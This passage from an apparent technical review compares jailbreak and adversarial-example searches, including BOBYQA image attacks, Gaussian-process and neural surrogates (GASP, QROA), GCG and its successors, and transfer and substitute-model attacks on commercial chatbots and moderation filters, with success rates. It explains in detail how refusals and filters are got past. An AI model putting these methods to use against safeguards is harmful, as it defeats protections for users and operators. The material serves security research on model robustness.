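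A search that only compares values can lose useful information. Suppose it has reached a loss of 7.6 and tries three separate changes. Change A gives a loss of 7.5, B gives 9.1 and C gives 7.4. A simple direct search moves to C and discards the other two values, while a linear model uses all three. B is the worst candidate but the most useful to the model, which predicts that reversing B would lower the loss by 1.5. Combining that reversal with A and C should bring the loss down to 5.8, and one more query can test this. The example assumes that B can be reversed, which is always true of a change in real numbers but not of a change in wording.

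A surrogate can also rank candidates that the searcher hasn't sent. The searcher can score a million of them on their own computer and send only the most promising. Even a crude surrogate is useful for this if it ranks good candidates above bad ones more often than chance would.

The case for a surrogate depends on whether the answer to one input helps to predict the answers to others. If it does, a search that ignores past values wastes queries; otherwise, fitting a surrogate is no better than choosing inputs at random. The cleanest test is to run the same search with and without the surrogate, but few papers do this.

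### BOBYQA against image classifiers

The most direct test of a Powell solver as an attack comes from image recognition. Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020), in *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, used BOBYQA to find small changes to a picture that make a classifier assign it to a wrong class chosen in advance. No pixel value may change by more than a limit ε, which is the kind of bound that BOBYQA accepts. If fᵢ is the classifier's output for class i and t is the chosen class, the loss is

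loss = log(Σᵢ≠ₜ fᵢ) − log fₜ

This loss falls as the classifier moves towards t, so it serves the same purpose as the target-phrase loss. Conditions are better than in most jailbreak searches, because the attacker sees all the outputs, can change each pixel value almost continuously, and normally gets the same outputs for the same picture.

The number of variables is still a problem. A picture from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 variables. The pictures from the larger ImageNet collection had 268,203, so BOBYQA's usual 2n + 1 points would require 536,407 queries. Ughi and colleagues reduced the problem in two ways.

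The solver worked on blocks of 50 variables, holding the rest fixed. It started with the parts of the picture where neighbouring pixels differ most, because changes there had the largest effect. Building a first model of each block took 51 queries, and improving on it took about five more. At that rate, 3,000 queries cover about 2,700 variables, so a full run on a CIFAR10 picture ended before the solver had worked on every variable.

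For ImageNet, the method also used a sequence of grids from coarse to fine. At first, each variable shifted one colour across a whole tile, so a grid of 4 × 4 tiles in three colours had only 48 variables. The method then split each tile into four and continued at the finer scale. A 20-token suffix has no obvious coarse version.

The main competing methods were two direct searches that consider only the corners (vertices) of the box of allowed changes, where every pixel value moves by the full +ε or −ε. The Parsimonious attack starts with every pixel at −ε and switches groups of them to +ε when that lowers the loss. The Square attack sets randomly chosen square patches to +ε or −ε.

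Ughi and colleagues found that the direct searches needed fewer queries when the limit ε was large, and that BOBYQA did best when ε was small. On CIFAR10, with a limit of 2% of the intensity range and 3,000 queries, BOBYQA's success rate was 1.15 times Square's, and 1.59 times Square's on a network defended by distillation. On ImageNet, with a limit of 1%, a defence lowered the success rate after 15,000 queries by 0.078 for Parsimonious and 0.051 for BOBYQA. They concluded that an attacker should prefer a model-based method once the task becomes difficult.

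Ughi, Abrol and Tanner's (2020) follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks*, was less favourable to BOBYQA. They attacked a larger network, ResNet50, with and without adversarial training, which defends a network by training it on attacked pictures. For each setting on CIFAR10, they took ten pictures from each of the ten classes and aimed each one at all nine wrong classes, which gave 900 attacks per method.

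| Target and limit on each pixel | Queries | Square | Parsimonious | BOBYQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, undefended, 5% | 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR10, undefended, 0.5% | 3,000 | 0.20 | about 0.13 | about 0.13 |
| CIFAR10, defended, 5% | 3,000 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet, defended, 10% | 15,000 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

BOBYQA isn't first in any of these rows. On ImageNet, its rate is 0.09 lower than that of Parsimonious, but this is only about two standard errors because the rates come from at most 200 attacks per method. Its lead of 0.17 over Square is too large to attribute to chance.

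Both papers found that BOBYQA does relatively better as the allowed change shrinks, but the second found this advantage in fewer settings. With the smallest limit on ImageNet, BOBYQA's final success rate was 1.42 times that of Square and at least similar to that of Parsimonious. It also led at small limits on CIFAR10 when the attacks could alter only the 1,000 pixel values in the areas of highest contrast. Without that restriction, Square was ahead on CIFAR10 even at a limit of 0.5%. The first paper also claimed that defences favour the model-based method, but this did not hold in general, since Parsimonious usually did best against adversarial training.

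The second paper deserves more weight because it covers more methods and more kinds of restriction. It concludes that searches limited to the vertices generally work better. It also shows how much a ranking of attacks depends on the target, since Square was the best attack on the undefended ImageNet network but fell far behind on the defended one.

One comparison does favour the fitted model. In the second paper, BOBYQA, Square and Parsimonious all did consistently better than the Frank-Wolfe attack, which estimates gradients from finite differences along random directions. But in Shi and colleagues' tests on smooth functions, finite differences had usually matched or beaten NEWUOA. The two results needn't conflict, because Shi and colleagues required high accuracy, whereas an attack can stop as soon as the classifier's predicted label changes.

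### The missing quadratic term

BOBYQA stands for "bound optimization by quadratic approximation", but the attack didn't use a quadratic. Ughi and colleagues compared two ways of building the model for a block of 50 variables. A linear model took 51 queries, and a quadratic model with a diagonal Hessian took 101. In their test on a picture of a handwritten digit, the quadratic model's 50 extra queries didn't lower the loss any further. The second paper repeats that a linear model works best and sets the Hessian to zero throughout.

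The published figures therefore provide little evidence about the least-change update that distinguishes NEWUOA and BOBYQA from simpler solvers. The researchers acknowledge that their attack was in effect closer to COBYLA, Powell's linear solver. They named it after BOBYQA because of how it handles bounds and because users could add the quadratic term. A test on one picture is weak evidence against quadratics in general, but leaving out the quadratic term makes sense when queries are limited, since the 50 queries saved are enough for most of another block.

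Dropping the quadratic may also explain why the vertex searches lost so little by not fitting a model. Over a box, a linear function always has its minimum at a corner. Finding that corner for 50 variables with a linear model takes 51 loss values. A search that starts at any corner and flips one variable at a time, keeping each flip that lowers the loss, also takes 51, but it can make progress before a model-based search has fitted its first model. Ughi and colleagues report that their solver usually reached a corner within five steps of fitting the model, so it often ended at a corner, where the vertex searches begin.

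This reasoning doesn't explain BOBYQA's lead at the smallest limits, which Ughi and colleagues attribute to the linear model being more accurate there. An attacker would have difficulty using that advantage on a language model, because the smallest available change is replacing one token, and that may already be a large change.

Literature searches found no published use of NEWUOA or BOBYQA to search for language-model jailbreaks. One may still exist, and researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished. The evidence on language models comes from other kinds of surrogate model, most often Gaussian processes.

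### How a Gaussian process differs from a quadratic

An interpolating quadratic predicts a single value for each input, whereas a Gaussian process gives a normal distribution whose mean is the prediction and whose variance measures its uncertainty. The user first chooses an average value μ and a covariance function k(x, x′), which sets how closely the values at two inputs should agree. The covariance is large for similar inputs and close to zero for very different ones.

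Suppose the searcher has queried N inputs and collected the results in a vector y. Let K be the N × N matrix of covariances between those inputs, and kₓ the vector of covariances between a new input x and each of them. The formulas that Lee and colleagues use are, for a constant μ,

mean(x) = μ + kₓᵀ K⁻¹ (y − μ)

variance(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ K⁻¹ kₓ

The mean is μ plus a weighted sum of the observed values' differences from μ, and queried inputs similar to x have the most influence on it. The variance is small near queried inputs and grows with distance from them.

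The table compares two models of a function of one variable with f(0) = 3 and f(2) = 1. The first is the Gaussian process with μ = 2 and k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). The second is the straight line through the two points, which is also the quadratic with the smallest Hessian that fits them.

| x | Straight line | Process mean | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
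| 3 | 0 | 1.31 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 10 | −7 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Far from the data, the line predicts −7, while the Gaussian process returns to the average with high uncertainty. NEWUOA would avoid the absurd prediction by keeping its step inside the trust region, and the Gaussian process has a similar safeguard built into its predictions.

A search uses the variance to calculate the expected improvement, shown in the last column. This is the average amount by which the value at x would fall below the best value so far, which is 1 here, counting any worse value as no improvement. The point x = 3 scores highest because its predicted value is fairly low and uncertain. The distant point x = 10 has the same mean as x = 1 but a higher score because its value is more uncertain. Bayesian optimisation fits the surrogate, queries the input with the highest score, adds the result to the data and repeats.

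A Gaussian process needs only a measure of similarity between inputs, which is its most useful difference from a quadratic model in a search over text. It can score every sentence in a list and choose the highest, whereas a quadratic solver proposes a vector that must still be projected onto text. A Gaussian process can also learn from all past results, while NEWUOA drops an old point for each new one. However, inverting K takes time proportional to N³, which limits how many results the process can use. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted theirs to a subset of at most 1,000 results.

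The choice of k is a strong assumption. If k rates two sentences as similar but the target responds to them quite differently, the prediction will be wrong and the variance will be too small to reflect the error.

### A trust region over token embeddings

*Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes the prompt search closest to Powell's approach. The search is built on TuRBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation with a trust region. TuRBO picks candidates only from a box around the best point so far. It doubles the sides of the box after a run of successes, halves them after a run of failures, and restarts when the box becomes too small. Unlike NEWUOA, it doesn't compare actual with predicted decreases.

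Maus and colleagues searched over token embeddings. For image generation, they optimised four tokens with 768 numbers each, or 3,072 variables, the same number as in a CIFAR10 picture. The search projected each proposed vector onto real tokens, sent the resulting prompt to Stable Diffusion, and scored the pictures with a separate classifier. The embeddings needn't come from the target model, so the searcher needs no access to its weights.

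The aim was to make the generator draw objects of a given class. A prompt succeeded if the classifier assigned most of its five pictures to that class. Most tasks allowed 5,000 prompts, which meant up to 25,000 pictures, and the hardest allowed 10,000 prompts. The baseline was a version of the Square attack adapted to embeddings.

| Task | Classes tested | TuRBO | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tokens allowed | 400 ordinary classes | 18.5% | 1.5% |
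| Any tokens allowed | 150 broader classes | 42.0% | 12.7% |
| No tokens close to the class name | 12 ordinary classes | 58.3% | 8.3% |
| No tokens close to the class name | 20 broader classes | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Tokens placed before an unrelated description | Ordinary classes | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Tokens placed before an unrelated description | Broader classes | 37.3% | 0.0% |

TuRBO led by a wide margin in every row. Maus and colleagues picked the classes in the middle rows from ones on which a search had already succeeded, which helps explain why the rates there are surprisingly high for a harder task. Since TuRBO had succeeded far more often than Square, most of those classes probably suited TuRBO.

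These results show that a search with a surrogate can work in embedding space, but they don't show how much the surrogate contributed, because the two methods also differ in how they generate candidates and how far they move. The adapted Square attack is quite unlike the version that did so well on images, because it adds random noise to about a tenth of the coordinates instead of jumping between extremes. Running TuRBO's candidate selection without the Gaussian process would have isolated the surrogate's effect, but Maus and colleagues didn't do this.

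For comparison, Maus and colleagues also tried two obvious prompts for each of the 400 ordinary classes: the name of the class, and a request for a picture of it. TuRBO could use the class name and try up to 5,000 prompts, but it found one with a lower loss than both obvious prompts for only 36.8% of the classes.

In their experiments on text, which didn't involve refusals, Maus and colleagues placed six optimised tokens before ordinary requests to a version of the chat model Vicuna. They tried to raise the perplexity of its answers, a measure of how unlikely a text is under another language model. Perplexity often rose tenfold, and many answers were irrelevant or in the wrong language. A few tokens can therefore disrupt a model's output, but disrupting an answer is easier than obtaining a particular harmful one. Perplexity can also take many values, whereas the refusal loss has only two,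 and Maus and colleagues warn that a two-valued objective might give their optimiser too little information.

### Jailbreak attacks that include a surrogate

Two later attacks did use surrogates to get past refusals, with access only to the target's text output. In *GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024), a language model trained for the task writes a set of readable suffixes for each harmful request. The same model converts each suffix into a vector, and a Gaussian process learns which vectors lead to answers that a judge scores as harmful. The search can propose only suffixes from this set, so the surrogate determines the order in which to try them. The attack then uses the results to train the language model further.

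In the 2025 version of the paper, Basani and Zhang tested GASP on 100 requests. By StrongREJECT's scoring, at least one of ten attempts succeeded for 84% of the requests on Mistral 7B, 99% on Falcon 7B, and between 31% and 34% on three Llama models. With a single attempt, the rates were 56%, 53%, and 7% to 15%, respectively. An attack called TAP, in which one language model rewrites requests for another, had higher single-attempt rates on four of the five targets, although it runs a new search for every request. The paper gives no ten-attempt rates for TAP because of the resources required, so the two attacks can't be compared at ten attempts.

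The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Basani and Zhang guided the search with their own judge, which scores answers on 21 criteria. When they also used this judge for the final count, the ten-attempt rate on Llama 2 was 64%, compared with 31% under StrongREJECT. They regard StrongREJECT as too strict, which may be true, but the search may also have exploited errors in their own judge.

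Their ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, doesn't isolate the surrogate's effect. According to the caption, it compares results with and without the Bayesian search, but according to the text, it also removes the further training of the suffix writer. Success fell without them, particularly on Mistral and Falcon. A useful control would have kept the training and picked suffixes at random from the same set.

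In another test, Basani and Zhang used StrongREJECT instead of their own judge to guide the search, and the success rate dropped noticeably. They explain that StrongREJECT misses subtle successes. Another reason may be that their judge gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points, so its total can take 43 values, compared with nine for StrongREJECT. A Gaussian process surrogate can learn more from small differences in score than from a long series of identical scores.

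*Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA* (Jawad, Chenik and Brunel, 2024) replaced the Gaussian process with a small neural network. The attack, QROA, makes many random variants of a suffix by swapping tokens, and the network predicts how each would score. QROA sends only the most promising variants to the target. A classifier rates the answers from 0 to 1, and the network learns from these ratings. The network's first layer uses token embeddings from an open model, so what it learns about one suffix also affects its predictions for similar ones.

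The experiment used 50 requests from AdvBench. The best suffix for each request was tested repeatedly, usually in about 30 trials, and the request counted as a success if the suffix worked in at least 20% of them.

| Target | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 70% | 84% | 92% |
| Vicuna 7B | 50% | 62% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| Llama 2 7B | 16% | 18% | 24% |
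| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 80% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24% | 32% | 44% |

These rates show that a search with a surrogate can find jailbreaks from text alone, at least on models from 2023 and 2024. They also show diminishing returns. On Llama 2, raising the budget from 5,000 to 30,000 queries made only four more of the 50 requests succeed. A suffix can also count as a success in this table even if it fails four times out of five.

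Jawad and colleagues also searched for a single suffix that works on many requests. They optimised a suffix on 20 requests and then tried it on 50 new ones. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it met the same 20% standard for 92% of the new requests, about the same rate as suffixes tailored to individual requests. Information from one request can therefore help with another, which bears on the claim that each answer should inform later choices. But a search can reuse a successful suffix without a surrogate, so this result doesn't show that the network was necessary.

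None of the main experiments replaces the surrogate network with random selection of variants, so the published results don't show whether QROA's success comes largely from the surrogate or from making thousands of small changes and keeping the best.

### Measuring what the surrogate adds

Lee and colleagues made the cleanest measurement of the benefit of fitting a model, although their targets were chatbots that give offensive replies, not models that refuse requests. They started with a large, fixed pool of sentences, some written by people and others by language models. They used a Gaussian process, with similarity based on sentence embeddings, to choose which sentences to send to the chatbot, and a classifier to score the replies. For comparison, they also sent sentences chosen at random. Both methods used the same pool, target, classifier and query budget, so the difference in success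 comes from how the sentences were chosen.

They also tested a method that uses no feedback from the target. It scores how offensive each sentence in the pool is in itself and sends the highest-scoring ones first. In a fourth method, the Gaussian process received this score as an additional feature. The table gives the share of 20,000 queries to BlenderBot, an open chatbot, that produced a reply the classifier labelled offensive.

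| Pool and number of sentences | Random | Gaussian process | Ranking | Process with ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, 1 million | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| OPT-66B, 500,000 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2, 116,000 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues, 63,000 | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| BAD, 63,000 | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% |

The surrogate raised the success rate to between 2 and 13 times that of random choice. The lower factors partly reflect the size of the pools. In Empathetic Dialogues, a random success rate of 2.8% suggests that about 1,800 of the 63,000 sentences would work. The Gaussian process found about 1,400 of them with 20,000 queries, while random choice would have found about 560. No selection method could have reached 10% on that pool with as many queries, since finding all 1,800 would give a success rate of about 9%.

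The advantage is smaller against the ranking. On three of the five pools, the ranking beat the Gaussian process that didn't have the offensiveness score. With the score, the process clearly beat the ranking on the two machine-written pools and roughly matched it on the other three. Assessments of a surrogate should therefore compare it with a simple rule of thumb.

In another experiment, the rule of thumb did worse than random choice. Lee and colleagues looked for toxic continuations of text by GPT-3, with a budget of 10,000 queries. Ranking inputs by offensiveness succeeded 24.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for random choice. The Gaussian process reached 50.6% without the offensiveness score and 59.1% with it. This is the best argument for learning from the target's answers, because a surrogate can correct a fixed rule that is wrong about a particular target.

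Lee and colleagues also let the search replace up to three words in a sentence, guided by a second Gaussian process. Success rose to 39.1% on the Bloom pool. They didn't test random replacements, so it is unclear how much of this increase came from the second Gaussian process and how much from having more sentences to choose from.

In one experiment with this version, people reviewed a sample of 500 replies. They considered 186 offensive, compared with 48 for each of two methods that generate test sentences with a language model. When the classifier labelled a reply offensive, the reviewers agreed 58.5% of the time, more often than for the other two methods. The search therefore did more than fool the classifier, although more than 40% of its apparent successes were false alarms.

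These experiments support using a surrogate to choose among existing texts. They don't show that a solver can find a useful text by moving through a space of vectors, as NEWUOA or BOBYQA would have to. The goal was also easier than finding a jailbreak. Lee and colleagues wanted as many different failures as possible, and even on the least productive pool, random choice produced one in every 125 queries. A jailbreak search needs a success on one particular request, and a well-defended model may refuse thousands of attempts in a row. If the judge gives every refusal the same score, the Gaussian process predicts that score for every candidate, and the search can only rank candidates by how much they differ from those already tried.

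## The case for gradients, from the target or from a substitute

The attacks in the last section learnt about their targets one answer at a time. A searcher who has the model's weights can compute a gradient, which estimates the effect of every possible token swap at once and takes only a few times as long as one evaluation. No small set of queries can do this, and a surrogate fitted to a few thousand answers must infer the effects of millions of swaps.

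Supporters of this approach also argue that it works without the target's weights. A searcher can calculate gradients on an open substitute model, then try the results on the closed target.

### One backward pass and millions of estimates

To calculate the loss, a program runs the text forwards through the network's layers. In a backward pass, it then applies the chain rule from the loss back to the input, which gives the gradient at every position. Let eᵢ be the embedding of the token now at position i, gᵢ the gradient of the loss there, and e_v the embedding of some other token v. The first-order estimate of what happens to the loss when v replaces the current token is

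estimated change = gᵢᵀ(e_v − eᵢ)

One matrix multiplication gives this number for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built the greedy coordinate gradient attack, or GCG, on this estimate. Each step works as follows:

1. A backward pass gives the estimates for all swaps.
2. At each of the 20 positions, the attack shortlists the 256 tokens with the lowest estimates, 5,120 swaps in all.
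3. It draws 512 swaps at random from the shortlist and calculates the true loss of each.
4. It makes the swap with the lowest true loss, even if that loss is higher than before.

After 500 steps, the attack has used 500 gradients and 256,000 true evaluations, and the evaluations take up most of the computing time.

The evaluations are necessary because the estimate assumes that the loss is linear, and a token swap can move the embedding a long way. For example, if a synthetic loss is (u − 1)² + (v − 1)² and the current token's embedding is at (0, 0), the gradient there is (−2, −2), so the estimated change in loss from swapping in a token at (u, v) is −2u − 2v. The real change is larger by u² + v², the squared distance between the two embeddings.

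| Token | Embedding | Estimated change | Real change | Angle to the downhill direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | −2.00 | −1.50 | 0° |
| B | (3, 0) | −6.00 | +3.00 | 45° |
| C | (1, 0.5) | −3.00 | −1.75 | 18° |
| D | (0, 2.5) | −5.00 | +1.25 | 45° |
| E | (−1, 0) | +2.00 | +3.00 | 135° |

A shortlist of two would contain B and D, both of which raise the loss. A shortlist of three would also include C, and evaluating the true loss for each candidate would then show that C is the best.

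*GlitchMiner* (2024), a study of tokens that models mishandle, also traces the errors in such estimates to distant tokens. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by first keeping the tokens whose direction lies closest to downhill, then favouring those with a large estimated decrease. In the example, a shortlist of two would contain A and C.

### What the gradient adds to the evaluations

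GCG's results show how much depends on the choice of swaps to evaluate. Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna 7B produce each of 100 harmful strings word for word. GCG succeeded with 88, and an older attack called AutoPrompt with 25. Both used the same shortlist size, number of evaluations and kind of gradient. However, AutoPrompt evaluates swaps at only one position in each step, while GCG evaluates swaps across the whole suffix. Two methods that follow the gradient through continuous space, without testing individual swaps, produced none of the strings.

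Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, point out that if the gradient were accurate, the top-ranked swap would be the best one and no shortlist would be needed. They tried to improve the ranking by altering the gradient. Each block of a language model adds the output of a module to the vector that entered the block, so the gradient through the block is also a sum of two parts. In most blocks of Llama 2 7B, the two parts pointed in conflicting directions. Halving the module's part raised the share of suffixes that produced the exact target phrase from 54% to 72%, and a further refinement raised it to 87%. The altered gradient therefore predicted the effect of swaps better than the exact one.

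The most direct measurement of the estimate's accuracy comes from a different task. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) used GCG to find inputs that strongly activate chosen features inside the model Gemma 2 2B. They tried swaps from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens and checked how the gradient had ranked the ones that improved the objective. These improvements were spread almost evenly over the ranks, but the largest were concentrated near the top. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, those with better ranks improved the objective more often. The estimate seems useful for discarding most of the vocabulary and occasionally for finding an excellent swap, but poor at ordering the remaining tokens. A jailbreak loss may behave differently, since some of these features respond to a single token, which gives the search little guidance.

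If the evaluations correct a noisy ranking, a rougher gradient should do almost as well. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) replaced GCG's gradient with a linear prediction from the model's internal vectors and kept the true evaluations. The success rates on HarmBench requests with the predicted and exact gradients, respectively, were 50.9% and 49.4% on Qwen2.5-3B, 19.4% and 17.2% on Llama 2 7B, and 4.4% and 5.0% on Qwen3-4B. All three differences are within the margin of error.

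Predicted gradients did much worse in attacks that alter the embeddings directly and take each step without comparing candidates. On Qwen2.5-3B, ten such steps succeeded 72.1% of the time with exact gradients and 18.7% with predicted ones. Errors can build up over ten steps if nothing corrects them. The contrast with GCG suggests that much of GCG's success comes from evaluating candidates, although the two kinds of attack differ in other ways.

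Neither experiment shows what happens with no gradient at all. Ciosek and colleagues' random baseline was a single random suffix with no search, so it doesn't test GCG with a random shortlist. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing this, using an improved GCG that tries one swap at each position and then concentrates on the position where the loss fell most. With gradients, this version needed about half as many evaluations as the original to reach the same success rate on Vicuna 7B. With random swaps instead, it still beat the original by about 30%.

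These figures suggest that using gradients cuts the improved attack's evaluations by roughly a third. For every 100 evaluations the original attack takes, the improved one takes about 50 with gradients and between 70 and 77 without, depending on how one reads "30%". The reduction is useful, but far smaller than one might expect from a method that ranks millions of swaps at once. However, Vicuna is an easy target, and gradients may help more on a model where few swaps help.

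### White-box attacks in 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks have raised success rates well above GCG's, mostly by changing the loss or the way the search spends its budget.

TAO-Attack ranks tokens by direction, as described above, and changes the loss in two stages. The first stage penalises refusals that follow the target phrase. Once the phrase appears, the second stage penalises continuations that look compliant but contain nothing harmful.

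*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drops the fixed target phrase, which a well-trained model is very unlikely to produce. In each round, the attack samples answers from the model under the current suffix, picks the most harmful and relevant one as the new target, and takes up to ten gradient steps towards it. If progress stalls, it lengthens the suffix.

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, keep GCG's steps but divide them differently. Their method, breadth-oriented suffix search, replaces one run of 500 steps with ten runs of 30, then continues the four most promising for 50 steps each. It selects these four partly by their loss on the requests that are hardest to break, because the average loss over all requests can keep falling through gains on ones that already succeed. Cardoso and colleagues gave a reason to expect breadth to help when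 they found that GCG runs from the same starting point often ended far apart.

| Test | Target | GCG | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | 98% | 100% |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 54% | 100% |
| Xu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 92% | 100% |
| Xiu and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | 27% | 98% |
| Xiu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 42% | 100% |
| Xiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 98% |
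| Xiu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 22% | 99% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 43.7% | 78.7% |

Attack success rates from different tests aren't comparable. GCG scores 98% on Vicuna in one test but 27% in another that limited every attack to 300 iterations and used a stricter judge. Xiao and colleagues' rates are for a single suffix that must work on 200 requests, while the other two tests optimise a suffix for each request.

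In Xu and colleagues' test, I-GCG, an earlier improvement on GCG, also reached 100% success on all three models. The final success rates therefore can't show whether TAO-Attack is better than I-GCG, although TAO-Attack's inventors report that it needs fewer iterations.

Xiu and colleagues also ran their attack on 40 open models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and report a 100% success rate on every one. They set no limit on the number of rounds, so the number used is more informative than the success rate. The attack took 13.68 rounds on average, or at most about 137 iterations. The average was 1.59 rounds for Llama 3.1 8B and 64.96 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and one request to MiMo-7B-RL took 926.

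Two features of this experiment weaken it as evidence for GCG's kind of search. The attack scores success by the same five criteria it uses to choose its target answers, so it may partly exploit errors in its own judge. By default, it also adjusts a continuous version of the suffix instead of testing token swaps as GCG does. The experiment is still strong evidence that an attacker with access to the weights can break open models of many sizes and from many developers. Xiu and colleagues' attack broke Qwen3-4B in about ten rounds on average, so GCG's 5% success rate on that model in Ciosek and colleagues' test doesn't show that newer models resist gradient-based attacks.

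The clearest evidence about what limits GCG comes from breadth-oriented search, which uses the same gradient, shortlist and total number of steps but raised the success rate on Llama 2 by 35 percentage points. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents with access to more than 30 published attack algorithms wrote new ones that beat them all, mostly by recombining parts of the published ones.

### Suffixes that transfer

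A searcher without the target's weights can optimise a suffix on open models and then send it to the target. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and then on Vicuna together with Guanaco, another open model. They tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests. The last column counts a request as a success if any of up to four suffixes worked.

| Target | Request alone | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of the suffixes |
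|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

On GPT-3.5, this took at most four queries per request. QROA, the attack with a neural-network surrogate, needed between 10,000 and 30,000 queries per request to reach similar rates on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The judges and the standards for success differed, but not enough to explain a gap of several thousandfold. When transfer works, it needs far fewer queries than any method that learns from the target's answers.

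Transfer has improved since then. With Llama 2 7B as the substitute, Xiao and colleagues' broader search raised GCG's average success rate on seven other models from 52.5% to 69.7%. The rate rose from 43.3% to 80.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 44.8% to 56.7% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The comparison doesn't include requests without a suffix, so some requests may have succeeded on weakly defended targets such as Mistral even without the attack.

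### Combining a substitute with queries

Transfer alone doesn't use the target's answers until the suffix is finished. Hayase and colleagues noticed that GCG needs gradients only to draw up its shortlist. The final choice needs only loss values, which can be obtained from an API that provides log-probabilities. The searcher can therefore use a substitute's gradients to draw up the shortlist and the target's own loss to choose from it.

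Their attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues a given text, made thousands of random one-token changes to the best prompt so far. It calculated the loss of each resulting prompt on an open substitute model, without using that model's gradients, and sent only the most promising few to OpenAI. The substitute had the same role as a fitted surrogate, but it was already trained, so building it took no queries.

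The attack tried to make the model produce each of 574 harmful strings exactly. It succeeded on 79.6% of them for at most 10 cents per string, and on 86.0% for at most 20 cents. The starting prompt, which the researchers had written to favour the target string, produced 28% of the strings before any search. The search then solved about 72% of the remaining strings at the lower budget and 81% at the higher one. It depended heavily on the starting prompt, and solved only 2 of the first 20 strings when it started from random prompts.

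Hayase and colleagues say that transfer alone can't make a model output an exact string, but their figures for transfer come from open targets. Suffixes optimised on Vicuna 13B never made Vicuna 7B output the target string, and suffixes optimised on Vicuna 7B failed on three other models. When the researchers used Vicuna 13B's gradients to shortlist candidates and Vicuna 7B's true loss to choose among them, the success rate on Vicuna 7B rose from zero to 38.8%. This comparison is convincing because the substitute and the target were the same in both runs. An exact string is a much harder goal than an ordinary jailbreak, for which many different answers count as a success.

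The variant with random swaps, which needs no substitute, also works on safety filters that return scores. Its 20-token suffixes got 91% of the harmful strings past OpenAI's moderation model and 87% past Llama Guard within 320 queries per string. The OpenAI figure overstates the attack's effect, because that model let through about 34% of the strings with no suffix.

### How alike must the two models be?

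The main objection to substitutes is that they help only if they resemble the target, and an outsider can't check this in advance. The 2.1% success rate on Claude 2 is the best-known example. Zou and colleagues suggest that their suffixes worked better on GPT models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. They also found that optimising for too long reduced transfer, as the suffixes came to depend on peculiarities of the substitute.

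A model can be a poor substitute even for another model in its own family. In Hayase and colleagues' tests, Vicuna 13B was a good substitute for the 33B version but a poor one for the 7B version. The attack on Vicuna 7B succeeded 38.8% of the time, compared with 79.1% when the shortlist came from Vicuna 7B's own gradients. In another experiment, random swaps on Vicuna 7B did at least as well as the original GCG. A badly matched substitute may therefore be worse than none, although the two experiments also differed in how they chose positions.

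One way to improve transfer is to use several substitutes. Adding Guanaco raised the transfer rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, though the rate on GPT-4 fell slightly. Another is to search more broadly, as Xiao and colleagues did. On Gemma 7B, this raised the rate only from 5.8% to 7.2% with GCG, but from 7.3% to 26.8% with I-GCG. A low transfer rate therefore doesn't prove that a target can't be attacked through a substitute.

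The best reply is that queries to the target can correct a poor substitute. Hayase and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 using an open model that had received no safety training. They considered it unsuitable for transfer alone for that reason, but the combined attack still succeeded on most strings. However, they didn't test a randomly chosen shortlist, so the experiment doesn't show how much the substitute helped.

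This reply also requires access to scores. In March 2024, OpenAI changed its API in a way that made the necessary log-probabilities much more expensive to recover, and Hayase and colleagues left attacks without them to future work. With text-only access, a searcher can still use a substitute to rank candidates, but a run of refusals that all get the same score provides no information for correcting the ranking.

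## The case for search with neither gradients nor a fitted model

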